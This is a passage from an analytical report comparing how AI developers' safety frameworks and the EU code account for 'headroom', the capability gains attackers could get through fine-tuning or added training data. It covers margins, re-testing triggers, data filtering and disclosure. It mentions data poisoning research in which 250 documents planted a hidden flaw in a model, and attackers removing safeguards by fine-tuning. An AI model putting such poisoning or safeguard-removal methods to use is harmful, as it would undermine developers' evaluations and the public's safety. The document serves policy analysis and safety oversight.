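#### Safety margins

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Evaluators were instead to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The main text of the current version contains neither requirement. It calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and the size of any margin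 depends on that argument.

Google sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each critical capability level. A model that reaches it may soon reach the critical level, possibly before the next scheduled assessment (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). This buffer allows for progress between tests, but it may be much too small to allow for retraining on missing data, which has raised mathematics scores by 20 points or more. In 2026, Google also added lower "tracked" levels, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so some precautions can begin earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

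The EU code comes closest to the inequality above. Signatories must include a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers bypass. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin or mention domain share, but potential gains from new training data fit under later improvements. OpenAI's framework has no numerical margin either, but it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, which amounts to rejecting the ceiling assumption in principle.

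#### Fine-tuned test models

OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and for fine-tuning when the company plans to release the weights. The gpt-oss experiment did this, though it used little new text. Under the EU code, which lists fine-tuning as one method, evaluators must match what realistic attackers could get out of a model.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require fine-tuned test models. But for models that could substitute for world-leading weapons specialists, it recommends that developers account for attackers who steal or modify the weights. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

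Google counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same main training run. That is sensible for small updates, but not for a version trained further on a billion tokens about one subject, since its skill in that subject could differ greatly from the original's.

#### Re-testing

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training that also counts efficiency improvements, or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. The compute trigger would miss most changes in domain share. Four passes through the beekeepers' archive come to 1.2 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training run, yet the best estimate was a 21-point rise in the exam score. Blakeney and colleagues raised mathematics scores by changing only the data mixture, with no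 extra compute.

Anthropic's current policy relies more on judgment. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model could improve in one narrow subject without seeming more capable overall, so the capability trigger works only if someone has already run the relevant test. OpenAI's framework also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new access to fine-tuning or a release of the weights, which is useful because those changes increase headroom even when the model stays the same. Under the EU code, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if further training undermines the original assessment.

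None of these triggers is tied to the training data. A simple addition would be to re-test models on a hazardous subject whenever the number of training tokens about it has, say, tripled since the last test, regardless of total compute.

#### Data filtering

The EU code lists filtering and cleaning training data among its examples of safety measures. It also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on how the developer releases the model. OpenAI removed hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss, a step Anthropic's policy doesn't mention. A developer that filters data and then relies on the lower score has a particular reason to measure headroom, because recovery experiments suggest that anyone who has the removed text can close the gap with few resources.

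#### An independent review

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criterion closest to headroom was how well a company explains its allowance for improvements made after training. The table shows the five highest-scoring companies' grades for that criterion, for matching attackers' efforts to bring out a model's abilities, and for how often they test their models.

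| Company | Later improvements | Matching attackers' efforts | Frequency of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Of the other seven companies, one scored 10% for later improvements and six scored zero. The contrast within OpenAI's row shows that a company can plan carefully to bring out what its current model can do and still say little about what the model might be able to do later.

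The grades cover written commitments, which can differ from practice. OpenAI scored 25% for later improvements, yet it ran the main public test of how dangerous others could make an open-weight model. Some grades are also out of date. Anthropic released the third generation of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their review, so its 100% for frequency presumably reflects the older rules.

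Complying with the EU code would not be enough to show that the current score can safely be treated as a ceiling. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, but says it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Objections to estimating headroom

**Scarcity of hazardous text** justifies setting headroom to zero only if someone has searched for the text and found almost none. Public text on a narrow hazardous subject may be scarce, and governments or companies may hold the rest. This would limit headroom even for a rich actor, and *Deep Ignorance* also expects text to be the main obstacle. But a small amount of text can raise skill substantially, as it did for Gleam and MoonBit, and repeating it, rewriting it or adding related text can raise skill further. A developer that has filtered its data also knows that at least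 the removed text exists. Scarcity is therefore usually a reason to put a realistic figure for the available text into the estimate.

**Tacit skill** raises a different doubt, since nobody learns to handle cell cultures well from reading alone. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models gave novices no clear advantage in completing the work, which supports this, although gpt-oss did well on a test of tacit knowledge. The doubt is mainly about whether the test measures the hazardous skill. If benchmark points translate poorly into laboratory success, both the current score and any predicted gain overstate the danger, and the score that counts as dangerous should be set higher. That is a reason to test people working with models, but it doesn't show that the score will stay where it is. It also has little force in hacking, where all the work takes place on a computer.

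If a model can search for the relevant paper, training it on the paper's contents may add little, as the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* suggested. This is a good reason to measure headroom with documents available, and the result will often be smaller than the closed-book figure. But this argument assumes that documents can raise the model's score, so the closed-book score is not a ceiling. Training may also still help when the user doesn't know what to search for.

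The most important practical objection is that worst-case estimates can overstate risk and delay useful models. Headroom is by definition a maximum, so estimating it means assuming that the attacker finds the best data and method within the budget. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-three chance at each of three steps: finding good text, training the model well and turning its answers into a working plan. If these are independent, the attacker succeeds about 4% of the time. A report that assumes success at every step will make the model seem much more dangerous than it is.

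Precaution also has drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, and *Open Technical Problems* notes that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in 2024 because, it said, they could be "overly conservative" and could also miss new risks.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting a range for each actor and how likely that actor is to get the text and make the attempt. A headroom estimate can also justify releasing a model, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. Where it can't, a developer has options short of cancelling the release. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. For an open-weight model, a developer can start with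 limited access and release the weights later. Waiting too long delays the benefits by some months, but a developer that releases the weights too early can't take them back. This seems to justify a fairly pessimistic estimate for open weights and something nearer the best guess for closed models.

### What would a reader need to know?

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish scores from before and after they add safeguards, partly because attackers might remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Even the earlier scores describe only a model trained on the original data. To judge headroom, a reader would also need to know:

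- who the assumed attacker is, what text they could obtain, and how much money, computing power and time they have
- roughly how many unique tokens on the subject the model saw, how often it saw them, and at which stage of training
- what the developer filtered out, how much of it there was, and how much the filter probably missed
- the scores without refusals, both with and without documents, and the score from guessing
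- how the score changed as the developer fine-tuned the model on growing amounts of relevant text, with the same experiment on a harmless subject for comparison
- whether the score was still rising when the experiment stopped
- the danger level, and when the developer set it
- what changes to the data or to people's access would lead to another test

*Open Technical Problems* notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much compute the filtering took. Some of the newest reports would have an obvious place for this information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on training, elicitation and independent testing.

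There are good reasons to withhold some details about datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's explanation that detailed reporting could help people poison the data or extract private information. The worry about poisoning has some support, since Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents gave a model a hidden flaw, regardless of the model's size.

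Publishing an estimate of how far a score could rise with more training data creates a hazard of its own. From a curve of score against added text, attackers would learn how much text they need to collect and whether the effort is worthwhile. A list of the terms used to filter documents could help them find that text, and a comparison of several models would show which one to start from. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because their users can do the extra training, but these are also the models for which readers most need the estimate.

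A developer could still publish the few totals that are most useful to readers, which are the assumed budget, the subject's token count to the nearest factor of ten, the range of estimated headroom and the safety margin. It could keep the sources, filter terms and training settings private, since most of the hazard is in those details. For the beekeeping model, the developer might report that a group with a stated budget could raise the score by 11 to 30 points and that the margin is 35. Even totals can be sensitive when the headroom is large and the model is already public, so the developer could then give the figures only to reviewers and publish the reviewers' conclusion.

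Anthropic's policy lets the company redact its risk reports to protect public safety, but the company must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer who examines a report sees almost everything and comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified. However, the policy guarantees a full outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Unless Anthropic's oversight trust asked for a review, the company could redact an estimate for a model below that threshold of how far its hazardous biological skill would grow with more training data, and no outsider would have to check the redaction.
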